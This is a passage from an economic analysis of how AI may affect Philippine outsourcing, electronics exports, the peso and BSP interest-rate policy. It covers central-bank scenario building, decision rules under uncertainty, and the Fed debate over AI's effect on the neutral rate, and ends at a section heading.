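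IBPAP had aimed for 1.97 million workers and $42 billion in revenue in 2026, but in June it was revising that forecast, according to Daily Tribune's *IBPAP to tweak IT-BPM's growth forecast* (2026). By July, the industry's revenue was still rising but its job growth was slowing, Ammachchi writes in *The Philippine Paradox* (2026). That month, IBPAP cut its 2028 targets, partly because of AI, Zapanta reports in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*. In the slower of IBPAP's two new scenarios, the industry would earn more than in 2025 but employ fewer people.

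| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, faster case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, slower case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, is almost the same in all three versions of 2028. IBPAP expects each worker to bring in about 10% more than in 2025, as it did in its 2022 plan, made before ChatGPT changed expectations about AI. It has lowered the amount of business it expects. IBPAP (2026) says the industry is moving "from capacity to capability", with growth coming from more valuable work, but its forecasts do not show an extra gain per worker.

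In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan doubts that the cut is strong evidence of AI's effects, because it partly corrects an overambitious target. Reaching 2.5 million workers would have required employment to grow 9.6% a year, more than twice the 2025 rate.

### Electronics and the chip boom

Electronics exports have risen sharply. Newsbytes.PH's *AI chip demand drives PH exports to record $8.8 billion* (2026) attributes the record total for goods exports in June 2026 partly to chips for AI and large data centres. Goods exports set another record in September, when electronics made up 70.1% of the total, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Electronics drive PH exports to record $9.87B in Sept* (2026). Electronics exports reached $7.40 billion in October, 76.5% more than a year earlier, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines' trade deficit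 widens to a record $6.9 billion in October* (2026).

How much the country gains depends on which stages of chip production it handles. A specialised company usually designs the chip. A fabrication plant then prints the circuits onto a disc of silicon. Another factory cuts the disc into chips, mounts each in a protective package with electrical contacts, and tests it. The Philippines works mainly in this last stage, assembly and testing. Design and fabrication usually earn more per chip. Executive Secretary Ralph Recto said on 25 October that the government wants to attract design, engineering and research, according to 蕃新聞's *菲律賓電子出口8月占68.1%，政府想往晶片設計走* (2026).

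Export figures count the full value of a chip, including the parts that came from abroad. Suppose a factory imports parts for $80, assembles them into chips and exports the chips for $100. The country keeps $20. If the price of the parts rises to $120 and the price of the chips to $140, exports grow by 40% but the country still keeps $20.

The October trade figures show how much this matters. Electronics imports rose 147.4% to $7.45 billion. Working back from the growth rates gives the change over the year:

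| Electronics trade | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | $4.2 billion | $7.4 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| Imports | $3.0 billion | $7.45 billion | +$4.4 billion |
| Balance | +$1.2 billion | About zero | −$1.2 billion |

Electronics therefore widened the country's trade deficit in the best month on record for electronics exports. They widened it by more than fuel did, even though the fuel import bill rose by about $0.8 billion. One month's figures may be misleading, because some of the imports could be parts that factories will export later. Others will have been phones, computers and equipment for use in the Philippines. The BSP would need import data that separate the two before it could say whether the boom is bringing in dollars.

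The exporters' association expects record goods exports of $108 billion in 2026, according to *Exports seen to reach record $108 billion this year* (Desiderio, 2026). This forecast is ambitious because exports in November and December would have to average about $11.6 billion a month, a billion more than October's record. It does not cover imports.

### From exports to the peso and inflation

The BSP follows exports, though it has no target for them, because they affect the current account, which is the balance of a country's trade in goods and services plus income and transfers such as remittances. The Philippines runs a deficit, which it has to cover with foreign investment, loans or its foreign currency reserves. The deficit was $15.44 billion in the first half of 2026, 51.7% more than a year earlier, according to *Current account gap widens as imports outpace exports* (Ta-Asan, 2026).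 In late 2025 the IMF had expected a deficit of 3.4% of GDP, or about $18 billion, for all of 2026 (*Philippines 2025 Article IV Consultation*, 2025). AMRO blames the wider deficit on energy. The deficit is also becoming harder to finance because the BSP expects weaker capital inflows, according to *BSP raises BOP deficit forecasts* (Ta-Asan, 2026).

A loss of outsourcing revenue would reach prices in two ways, which work against each other.

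The first is the exchange rate. Outsourcing companies earn dollars and sell many of them for pesos to pay salaries and rent. If they earn less, they sell fewer dollars while importers need as many as before, so the peso weakens and imports become more expensive. As a hypothetical example, if the peso lost 5% and a tenth of that reached consumer prices, inflation would be half a percentage point higher for about a year. Sudden capital outflows can move the peso much faster than trade does.

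The second is spending. Workers who lose their jobs, or whose pay stops rising, buy less. So do the restaurants, landlords and transport companies that depend on them, especially in cities with many call centres. Employers elsewhere find it easier to recruit and have less need to raise wages. The output gap becomes more negative and inflation falls.

The exchange rate usually reacts first, so a weaker peso could raise inflation before weaker spending brings it down. The BSP would then see higher inflation and lower growth together, much as it has with oil shocks. A weaker peso also offsets some of the damage, because call centres pay their staff in pesos and charge in dollars, so they can offer clients lower prices. In 2025 the IMF's executive directors urged the Philippines to keep letting the exchange rate absorb shocks, and to intervene only temporarily when markets become disorderly.

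AI could also have the opposite effect. If it helped outsourcing companies win more business, or if electronics factories kept more of the value of their exports, the extra dollars would support the peso and make imports cheaper. The extra income would also raise spending, which would push up prices for local services.

### If outsourcing revenue fell by a tenth

A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. A tenth of the 2025 revenue is:

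0.1 × $40.3 billion = $4.0 billion a year

Doubling the first-half deficit gives a current account deficit of about $31 billion for 2026. Losing $4.0 billion, or roughly 0.8% of GDP, would raise it by 13% to about $35 billion. The loss would be large enough to affect the peso, though smaller than the rise in the deficit already under way.

The true effect on the current account would be somewhat smaller, because a shrinking industry buys less foreign software and equipment and sends less profit to foreign owners. The calculation also holds everything else constant, but a weaker peso would reduce imports.

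Electronics could replace the lost dollars, but how easily depends on the share of each export dollar that stays in the country:

extra exports needed = $4.0 billion / share kept

| Share kept (hypothetical) | Extra electronics exports needed each year |
|---|---|
| 10% | $40 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion |
| 40% | $10 billion |

If exports stayed $3.2 billion a month above their year-earlier level, as they were in October, they would bring in an extra $38 billion a year. If the country kept 20% of that, it would gain almost $8 billion, about twice the loss. But this calculation subtracts only the imported parts that go into exports. At the same 20% share, October's extra exports would have needed about $2.6 billion of imported parts, while electronics imports rose by $4.4 billion. Unless much of the remaining $1.8 billion went into inventory for later export, the boom is not currently offsetting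 the loss.

Even if chip exports brought in enough dollars to replace those lost from outsourcing, many people would be worse off. New chip orders would not by themselves give laid-off call centre workers new jobs, and the electronics factories may be in another province. The peso could hold steady while spending fell in the cities that depend on outsourcing.

### Does AI replace outsourced work or help to sell more of it?

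At the Bangkok meetings Krishna Srinivasan, who heads the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, said that what matters is "whether AI augments workers or automates jobs", according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026). In outsourcing, even AI that helps workers can reduce their number. The number of jobs depends on two quantities:

workers needed = enquiries to handle / enquiries per worker

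Punongbayan cites research in which an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced. If output per worker rises 15%, a company needs 13% fewer people for the same work, or 15% more work to keep everyone.

Optimists expect it to do so. Lower costs let companies cut prices, so existing clients send more work and businesses that could not afford outsourcing become clients. Philippine companies could also move into financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated systems. Pessimists answer that a bank's customers will not call more often just because calls cost less to answer. AI can also handle some enquiries without a worker. A client might then run the system in its own country, since low Philippine wages matter less when the work needs few people.

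The growth in jobs up to 2025 counts against the prediction of an early collapse. But Punongbayan points out that AI may still have displaced some workers, because companies may have cut some positions while adding others, or might have hired more without AI. Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and US employment. A Stanford study in August found that workers aged 22 to 25 were doing worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others, largely because companies were hiring fewer of them.

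Total revenue and employment cannot settle the question. Revenue per worker is not enough either, because clients may demand lower prices when AI makes workers more productive, and revenue per worker then stays flat. More detailed data from companies would help:

| Data | If AI mainly displaces workers | If AI mainly helps to sell more |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries that workers in the Philippines handle | Grow more slowly than enquiries per worker | Grow at least as fast as enquiries per worker |
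| New contracts at companies that use AI heavily | No more than at other companies | More than at other companies |
| Recruitment of beginners | Falls most at companies that use AI heavily | Holds up at those companies |

US politics complicates the comparison. The Keep Call Centers in America Bill in Congress and proposals from the US communications regulator would discourage companies from sending such work abroad. North America buys about 70% of Philippine outsourcing, so clients could postpone expansion for reasons unrelated to AI. Trade policy would be the more likely cause if jobs disappeared mainly in work for American clients, at companies with and without AI, whereas AI would be more likely if work for European and Asian clients shrank as well.

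The BSP could ask for these figures in its regular surveys of companies, and the statistics agency could add a question about AI to the labour force survey. Recruitment is probably the best early sign, because a company can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone.

### What an interest rate cannot do

The BSP sets one policy rate for the whole economy. If outsourcing workers lose their jobs because foreign clients are having a bad year, a lower rate helps by keeping up demand at home until many of the workers can return.

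A rate cut helps much less if the jobs are gone for good. Cheaper credit may lead a hospital to expand, but a former call centre agent would still need training to manage medical records. If employers cannot find the skills they need, additional demand raises wages and prices more than employment. A lower rate would also tend to weaken the peso, and with inflation above 7% the BSP has little room for that.

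Retraining therefore falls to the rest of the government and to employers. IBPAP runs free courses with the education department and the agencies for technical education, digital technology and economic zones. The Trabaho Para sa Bayan Act requires a ten-year national employment plan that includes retraining. Economic planning secretary Arsenio Balisacan has called for better infrastructure and for preparing workers for AI, according to Lopez (2026) in *Balisacan*. AMRO recommends faster internet, cheaper utilities and fewer limits on foreign ownership. It also welcomes a proposal to raise public spending on education to 4% of GDP, from an average of 3.2% over the past decade.

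Punongbayan asks what workers should be retrained for, and wants the government to judge courses by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more. If AI takes over the simple tasks beginners learn from, companies will also need paid apprenticeships, or they will eventually run short of experienced staff. Money is another obstacle. Francis Mark Quimba of the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a government research institute, found that most local governments were poorly or only moderately prepared to adopt AI themselves. "The intent is there, but the implementation and budget allocation are not," Quimba said, according to the institute.

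## Building scenarios for AI

In Bangkok, Remolona asked for a wider range of scenarios, which was the closest he came to naming a method. A scenario is a consistent account, with numbers, of how the economy could develop. A central bank uses it to test a policy, even if it doesn't consider that outcome the most likely. Fed staff have worked this way since 1968, when they sketched two possible outcomes of a crisis over the price of gold. *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020* (Herbst, Konzem and Scofield, 2026) counts 1,265 scenarios that the staff presented to the Fed's rate-setting committee over those years.

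### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A forecast gives the outcome a central bank considers most likely. Many banks publish it as a fan chart, with bands around the forecast that get wider the further ahead it looks. They usually base the width on past forecast errors. If a bank's forecasts for the year ahead have missed by less than 1.5 percentage points nine times out of ten, a forecast of 3% gets a band from 1.5% to 4.5%. The band shows how large the error is likely to be if the future resembles the past, but it doesn't show what could cause the error.

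A scenario begins with a cause, such as a sudden rise in energy prices, and traces its effects on growth, jobs and inflation. It usually has no probability attached. Herbst and colleagues found that Fed staff did not write more pessimistic scenarios when they thought the risks to growth were mostly on the downside.

The BSP's Monetary Policy Report presents the inflation forecast as a fan chart and lists events that could push inflation up or down. Some of its policy statements have also included a "risk-adjusted" forecast, which shifts the central figure to allow for those events. This works well for a rise in bus fares or electricity charges, where the direction of the effect is clear, but economists disagree on whether AI will raise or lower inflation over the next few years.

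Averaging economists' views does not help. Suppose half of a bank's economists expect AI to lower inflation to 2% and the other half expect it to raise inflation to 5%. The average is 3.5%, which none of them expects, and an interest rate chosen for 3.5% would be wrong whichever half is right.

Even an accurate forecast can mislead a central bank that does not know what is driving the result. US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, which could mean that AI has raised potential output or that the economy is overheating (Duprey, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Wants to Know If AI Can Transform the Economy*). History does not show which explanation is right. John Williams of the New York Fed pointed out that the productivity boom of the late 1990s came with low inflation, but that many other things were happening at the time (*Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time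 policymaking*).

### Choosing the uncertainties and giving them numbers

A central bank cannot model every uncertainty about AI. Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each already make 32 combinations. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* considers security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation, among other uncertainties, and reduces them to five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also has five scenarios but builds them from only two variables. One variable is whether using AI to automate research makes AI improve much faster.

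A central bank can drop any uncertainty that would not change its interest rate within two or three years. For the BSP, that probably leaves how quickly foreign clients hand outsourced work to AI, whether the worldwide boom in data centres continues, and how much more productive Philippine companies become. The bank then gives each a number. The figures below are hypothetical and show the difference from the BSP's ordinary forecast after two years.

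| | Fast gains | Slow gains | Investment bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, per year | +1 point | +0.1 points | No change |
| Outsourcing revenue | −10% | No change | No change |
| Electronics exports | +20% | No change | −30% |
| Dollars the country earns, per year | −$0.5 billion | No change | −$5.3 billion |

The last row follows from the two above it. Outsourcing earned $40.3 billion in 2025. Electronics exports at October's pace come to $88.8 billion a year, of which the country is assumed to keep 20%:

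fast gains = −0.1 × 40.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 88.8 = −$0.48 billion

investment bust = −0.3 × 0.2 × 88.8 = −$5.3 billion

On these assumptions, the Philippines would lose far more foreign currency if the AI boom collapsed than if AI took a tenth of its outsourcing business, because in the second case chip orders would make up for most of the lost outsourcing. The result depends on the 20% share, which is a guess, though writing the numbers down lets others challenge them. It also assumes that a bust leaves outsourcing unchanged, but clients short of money might cut outsourcing, or might do more of it to save on wages.

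The oil price should be the same in all three scenarios, so that any difference between them comes from AI. The bank can then repeat the exercise with more expensive oil.

### Running the scenarios through a model

The BSP's main model for forecasts beyond the next few months is the Policy Analysis Model for the Philippines. Its core equations link the output gap, inflation, the exchange rate and the policy rate. A model of this kind has no variable for AI, so economists have to express AI's effects through the variables it does have. They enter faster productivity growth as higher potential output, lost call centre contracts as weaker foreign demand and a weaker peso, and more expensive chips as higher import prices. They then calculate how far inflation and output move from the ordinary forecast in each quarter.

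The translation involves a lot of judgement. In the BIS model, inflation fell or rose at first depending on whether households expected the gains. The bank should therefore run the fast scenario both with and without households expecting them.

Fed staff typically used a single model for each scenario, adjusted the results by judgement, and spent much less effort on the scenario than on the main forecast. Alan Blinder, then a Fed governor, said of an earlier and much criticised model that "nobody has to believe these numbers", but that there was no other way to get any. A model does keep the assumptions consistent, so economists cannot, for example, assume a collapse in exports and forget its effect on the peso.

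To compare interest rates, the bank runs every scenario once for each rate it is considering, and scores the results. A common score is:

loss = (inflation − target)² + (output gap)²

Inflation one percentage point above target with an output gap of −1% gives a loss of 2. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same size. A bank that cares more about inflation can give the inflation term a larger weight.

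### Signs that show which scenario is unfolding

The bank should decide in advance what evidence would point to each scenario, because people can later interpret almost any figure to fit what they already believed. The IMF's 2026 energy scenarios are a good example, and they also show how such evidence can mislead.

In April, the IMF published an adverse scenario in which higher energy prices cut world growth in 2026 to 2.5% and raised inflation to 5.4%. In a severe scenario, growth fell to about 2%. The main forecast assumed oil at $82 a barrel and the adverse scenario $100, so anyone could check which was closer. In July, market prices implied an average of $78 for the year, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). By October, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the expected average had risen to $95.74, close to the adverse scenario's $100.

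Growth did not follow, and the IMF's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, about the same as in the most optimistic of the April scenarios, according to Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*. One reason was investment in AI. Another was that countries found other suppliers, used their reserves and switched to other fuels. According to ThaiPublica's report on the IMF's October briefing, the IMF's research director, Silvana Tenreyro, said growth would have been 2.5% without these adjustments. That is the figure in the adverse scenario. People could therefore tell from the oil price which shock had arrived but not how much damage it would do, so a bank needs signs for both.

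With AI, the same data can fit several scenarios. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has raised investment and chip prices in the United States, but that its effects on jobs and productivity appear small so far. The same pattern would appear early in a period of fast gains or a year before a bust. Growth in data-centre spending is therefore a poor indicator of which scenario is under way, even though it is easy to measure. Other central banks can look for better indicators in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026), a guide by Fed staff to public data on AI.

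For the BSP, useful signs might look like this, again with hypothetical thresholds:

| Sign | Scenario it points to |
|---|---|
| Call centres hire 15% fewer beginners in a year while their revenue holds up | Fast gains |
| Companies that use AI heavily show no extra growth in output per worker for two years | Slow gains |
| Orders for memory chips fall by 20% within two quarters | Investment bust |

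### The AI scenarios that already exist

In October 2025, the IMF described two ways the AI boom could go wrong (*Press Briefing Transcript*, 2025). Central banks could have to raise interest rates to contain prices, or markets could fall sharply, reducing consumption and investment. In January 2026, the IMF estimated that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth that year and 0.1 to 0.8 points per year after that, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*.

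The IMF's October 2026 outlook forecasts that the world economy will grow 3.4% in 2027 and that world inflation will fall to 4.1%, from 4.7% in 2026. Its section on risks has a chart of forecast uncertainty as well as scenarios, including one for trouble in commodity and bond markets. AI also affects the main forecast. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. A central bank that adopts the IMF's forecast as its view of the world economy also adopts that assumption, perhaps without noticing.

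The IMF's most detailed work on AI scenarios came from a workshop in December 2025. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe two five-year scenarios. In one, regulation, power shortages and slow-moving organisations slow the adoption of AI. In the other, which they call runaway diffusion, AI spreads quickly through services and industry and displaces more workers early on. They conclude that policymakers cannot assume any single future for AI, although they call the slower scenario the "baseline".

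The Fed's scenarios became public on 16 November, when Warsh opened a conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco. He said the staff had begun to generate "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", and described three (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* gives the fullest summary of them. Warsh did not give a growth rate or an unemployment rate for any of the scenarios, or say what inflation would do. Inflation is the most important addition for a bank whose main task is price stability.

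*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for its scenarios. In its model of the US economy, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations.

| Source | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pringle | Shared gains | Growth stays above its long-run average, with nearly full employment |
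| EconoTimes | Job displacement | Growth is above average, but so is unemployment |
| EconoTimes | Disappointment | Share prices fall and unemployment rises more; the economy recovers without the productivity gains |
| Korinek and colleagues | Modest change | AI adds less than 0.5 points to GDP growth by 2030 and 0.1 points to unemployment |
| Korinek and colleagues | Substantial change | GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030 |
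| Korinek and colleagues | Extreme change | GDP grows 15% a year by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published this paper. Charles Jones, a co-author, is on leave from Stanford at Anthropic and is one of three leaders of the Fed task force behind the conference. The other two are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Asha Sharma of Microsoft, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). They know the technology well, but their employers and investments depend on it, so a central bank has good reason to get its numbers from more than one source.

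### Do they cover very fast progress?

Only some of them do. The top of the IMF's January range, 0.8 points a year, is tiny compared with growth of 15%. Both of the IMF workshop's scenarios assume that AI improves rapidly and differ in how fast people adopt it, so they leave out the possibility that the technology stalls. Warsh's optimistic scenario could mean growth of 3% or of 15%.

The argument for including very fast progress is that AI may speed up research, including research on AI. Warsh said electricity and the combustion engine led to decades of further inventions but did not automate the creation of ideas. Some participants at the IMF workshop said parts of the technology industry now consider eight to ten years a conservative estimate for reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of work without supervision.

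The main counterargument is that the slowest step limits the whole process. If a job takes 100 hours and AI does half of it ten times faster, the job now takes 55 hours, and output per hour rises by 82%. Even infinitely fast AI could only double output per hour, because the other 50 hours of work would remain. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that the share of tasks AI can do probably matters more for growth than how well it does each one. But that share is rising, and in the extreme scenario AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

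A central bank should include such a scenario even if it seems unlikely, because the effects would be so large. If Philippine outsourcing lost half its revenue, the country would earn about $20 billion less a year, or roughly 4% of GDP. Revenue may not fall in proportion to the work AI can do, but a test that assumed a loss of one tenth would leave the BSP unprepared. Today's policy rate can't influence the economy in 2030, but investors could sell the peso as soon as they expected the loss.

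### Choosing an interest rate when the scenarios disagree

Scenarios often point to different interest rates. For example, a hypothetical central bank is deciding whether to hold or cut its rate, whereas the BSP's choice in December 2026 is between holding and raising. The hypothetical bank has calculated the loss in each scenario, and its economists give fast gains a probability of 0.3, slow gains 0.5 and an investment bust 0.2.

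| | Fast gains | Slow gains | Investment bust | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.40 | 3 |
| Cut | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.45 | 2.5 |

The expected loss is the average loss, weighted by probability:

hold = 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.40

cut = 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.45

By this rule the bank should hold. But a bank that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should cut. Regret is the extra loss from not having made the better choice for the scenario that occurred. If the bank holds and a bust follows, it loses 4 when it could have lost 1, so its regret is 3. If it cuts and gains turn out to be slow, its regret is 2.5.

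The rules give different results because only one of them uses the probabilities. Holding is the right choice in the most likely scenario, and its worst mistake has only a 20% chance of happening, but the regret rule gives that mistake full weight regardless of its probability.

Expected loss is the better rule when the bank has good evidence for its probabilities and makes similar decisions often, so that good and bad luck even out. With AI, the probabilities are close to guesses, and the choice here depends on them. If the economists move one percentage point of probability from slow gains to the bust, the expected loss is 1.44 for holding and 1.435 for cutting, so the bank would cut under this rule.

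The regret rule makes more sense when nobody can defend the probabilities and a mistake would be hard to reverse. But its result depends heavily on which scenarios are on the list. Suppose someone adds an oil shock in which holding causes no loss and cutting causes a loss of 4. The largest regret from cutting is now 4, so the bank would hold under the rule, even if the oil shock has only a 1% chance of happening. Whoever draws up the list can therefore determine the decision, so the bank should settle the list before it calculates any losses.

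It should also look for a third option, such as making half the cut. If the losses were midway between those from the full cut and those from holding, they would be 1, 1.25 and 2.5. The expected loss would be 1.425, almost the same as for holding, and the largest regret would be only 1.5. When the two rules disagree by this little, a small step is often better than either of the original choices.

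### Why publish them?

Critics can fairly object that scenarios don't commit anyone to anything. Warsh said the outcome that proves most accurate is probably not among the Fed's examples. A bank with six vague scenarios can always point to one afterwards and claim it foresaw what happened. The same problem affects the evidence that scenarios work. Herbst and colleagues found that the most accurate Fed scenarios often anticipated major developments, even if they got the size wrong. But with half a dozen scenarios on both sides of the forecast, one is likely to be close to what happens.

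Scenarios can still be useful inside a central bank. When reporters asked about tariffs in December 2024, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, referred to scenarios that staff had prepared years earlier. But outsiders could not have used them to hold the Fed to account at the time, because the Fed releases these documents only after several years. In April 2026, the most recent ones available were from 2020.

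Publishing scenarios with numbers makes the bank easier to check, as the IMF's oil prices did. Stated triggers go further. A bank should not promise a particular interest rate, since other things will have changed by then, but it can promise to review its decision and explain the result. Suppose the hypothetical bank has announced that it will do so if orders for memory chips fall by 20%. It puts the chance of such a fall at 10% under fast gains, 20% under slow gains and 70% in a bust. If orders do fall, it multiplies these figures by its original probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%:

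| | Fast gains | Slow gains | Investment bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in orders | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After the fall in orders | 11% | 37% | 52% |

The expected loss is now 2.30 for holding and 1.44 for cutting, so cutting is the better choice under both rules. If the bank held anyway, it would have to say which of its published numbers it no longer believed.

If the BSP publishes a bust scenario, newspapers may report it as a prediction, and investors may sell before the central bank has decided anything. A single month's data can also set off a trigger by chance, which is a reason to require two quarters of data. The BSP could limit these risks by placing the AI scenarios next to the fan chart in its Monetary Policy Report, with the assumptions in a table and a date for the next review.

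## Setting the interest rate when AI's effect on productivity is unknown

To use its scenarios, a central bank has to turn a guess about productivity into an interest rate. If AI raises potential output, the economy can produce more before prices rise, so the policy rate can be lower. But if people expect AI to keep the economy growing faster for years, they want to borrow and spend more now, which raises the neutral rate, r\*, and means the policy rate has to be higher. Officials at the Fed, several of them optimistic about AI, disagree about which effect is larger.

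### Warsh and Jefferson

Levin recalls that six months before becoming Fed chair, Warsh wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". The reasoning is that AI cuts costs and raises potential output, so a central bank that mistakes the faster growth for overheating will raise rates when it could be cutting them. Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, took a similar view. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) point out in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* that on this view r\* must be lower, since the Fed could keep real interest rates low for a long time without overheating the economy.

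*Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting Warsh, adds that if the Fed underestimates how much the economy can produce, its low estimate would partly come true, because high rates discourage the investment and hiring that would have expanded production.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, answered on 13 November that if AI permanently raises productivity growth, companies will want to invest more and will need more funding. That demand for funding would raise interest rates over time, even if inflation declined, Rugaber reports. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, had made the same argument in February and added that people who expect higher pay over their working lives save less, so there is less money to lend just as companies want to borrow more. Barr had already raised his long-run estimate of r\* modestly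 because of higher productivity.

Jefferson and Warsh agree about AI's current effect on inflation. Jefferson told a Brazilian central bank conference on 19 November that AI investment was raising demand and inflation, and that productivity could ease prices only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Warsh had said much the same in Bangkok. They disagree about what follows once the productivity gains arrive.

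How AI should affect the interest rate depends on how long the productivity gains last, as Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, explained in a May 2026 speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. If productivity rises above its normal path and then drifts back, costs fall but people have no reason to expect further increases in income, so inflation and interest rates tend to fall. If productivity growth stays high for years, people spend and invest more because they expect higher incomes, and he said this extra demand can outweigh the fall in costs.

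Warsh's case for low rates therefore fits a temporary productivity gain better than the lasting one he predicts. On 16 November he said that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. Jefferson's argument is strongest in that case. Warsh could still be right for a few years if supply grows faster than spending by households and companies.

### What the Fed has done so far

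The Fed's decisions under Warsh have not followed his theory. In his 28 August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), he put inflation at 3.7% and said the labour market was consistent with full employment. He said he would be "hard pressed" to call broad financial conditions restrictive, and that the work of the Fed's task force on AI would have no bearing on current decisions.

On 16 September the Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, its first move under Warsh, even though President Trump has long demanded lower rates (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). The decision was unanimous and brought the rate to a range of 3.75% to 4%. It was the first increase in three years (Almazora, 2026, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*).

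The Fed left the rate unchanged on 28 October, although Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack pushed to raise it another quarter point, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Warsh said September's increase was "starting to work some". Inflation then accelerated in October, and many of his colleagues signalled support for another increase. Schneider reported that a quarter-point increase was generally expected at the meeting on 8 and 9 December.

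### Why faster growth raises the neutral rate

Economists often express Jefferson's and Barr's conclusion with this formula:

r\* = ρ + γg

Here g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. The letter ρ (rho) measures impatience as the interest rate people would need in order to save if they did not expect to become richer. The letter γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as their consumption rises.

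The formula comes from a household's choice between spending a dollar today and saving it to spend 1 + r dollars next year. The household is content with its plan when both options are worth the same to it. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth 1/c^γ to someone who consumes c. Next year's consumption is c(1 + g), and impatience reduces the value of anything next year by a factor of 1 + ρ. The two options are therefore equal when:

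1/c^γ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × 1/(c(1 + g))^γ

Multiplying both sides by c^γ and rearranging gives:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

For small percentages, this is almost the same as r = ρ + γg.

People who expect to be richer next year would like to spend some of that money now. They cannot all do so, because the economy has not yet produced the extra goods, and the interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to wait. With ρ at 0.5%, one more point of growth has this effect:

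| | r\* when g = 1% | r\* when g = 2% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1 point |
| γ = 2 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 2 points |

Łukasz Rachel of University College London gets a result between the two from a much larger model of saving and investment in rich countries. Rachel says that one percentage point of growth moves r\* by about 1.5 points (Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues, 2025, *Is the neutral rate of interest going to start climbing*, a Brookings Institution podcast).

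### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a single typical household with no government and no retirement. Rachel's model includes both, and both have large effects on r\*. Workers in the 1970s could expect about seven years of retirement. Today's workers can expect more than 20, so they save more, which lowers r\*. Government borrowing raises r\* by one to two basis points for each percentage point of debt relative to GDP. Debt in rich countries rose from under 30% of GDP to about 90%, which added roughly one percentage point to r\*. Slower growth and longer retirements outweighed this, and Rachel's estimate of r\* fell from about 5% in the 1970s to around 0.6%.

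The effect on r\* also depends on who receives the gains from AI. Musalem notes that r\* could fall even while the economy grows if AI displaces workers and more of the country's income goes to people who save most of what they earn. The effect also depends on where the growth occurs, because g is growth in consumption rather than output. Cristina Arellano of the Minneapolis Fed says in Horwich that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, so a boom concentrated in technology may have a smaller effect on r\*.

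The extra demand for funding in Jefferson's argument is hard to see in total US investment so far. AI could account for around a fifth of private investment by 2027, according to McKay. But private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing investment has fallen.

The formula also has little support in the historical data. In Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn cites a 2016 study by Hamilton and colleagues in which the link between growth and real interest rates is clear in a simple model but doubtful in the data. Chinn was responding to Miran, who had argued in the Financial Times that real rates were high because rapid growth was coming. That argument is closer to Jefferson's than to the one Miran made as a governor.

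### How economists estimate r\*

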